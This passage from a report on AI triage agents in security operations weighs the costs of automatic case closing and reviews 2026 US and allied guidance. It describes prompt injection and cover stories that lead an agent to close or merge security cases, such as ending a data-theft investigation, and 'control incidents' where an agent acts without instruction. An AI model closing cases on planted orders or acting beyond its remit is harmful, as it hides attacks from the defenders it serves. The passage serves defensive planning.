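A rough estimate from the three new simulated periods is that, with one attack a week and the other rates unchanged, Gemini 4 would miss about one attack a year that would otherwise be detected and save analysts about 1,300 hours. If analysts spent those hours on alerts that nobody reads now, they might well find more than one attack. If the company cut staff instead, it would be less safe. The estimate leaves out induced closures, and including them would make automatic closing look worse.

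Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the 3CX breach to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) warns that human approval isn't always the right safeguard once companies run thousands of agents.

### What official guidance says

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), the most recent American guidance, covers this problem only in part. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The guidance's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

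The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. A footnote counts actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they are not treated as the primary cause of a control incident. Closing a case because of a planted order therefore seems to fall outside the definition. Closing one because of a cover story probably does too, since the operator told the agent to close harmless cases, even though the cover story itself gives no order.

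None of the technical controls mentions closing security cases, but several are useful for a triage agent. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access they need, which could mean letting an agent close minor alerts but not merge cases or change severities. They also recommend a written policy with automated enforcement, much like Canale's fixed rule, and a way to block an agent quickly. Organisations should test these controls with their own attacks before relying on them.

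Earlier international guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, addresses human approval more directly. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it in May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice that people should approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as deleting critical records. Merging cases in Cortex could qualify, because it permanently deletes one of them. The agencies also advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

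The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarises the advice as deploying agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks. Closing the customer-table export case would end the investigation of a data theft, though it can look low-risk because it only edits a record. In separate advice from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends approval points for higher-risk activities and says organisations should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse an agent's actions.

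More specific American advice may follow. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed as future work an update to SP 800-61, the agency's main guide to cybersecurity incident response.
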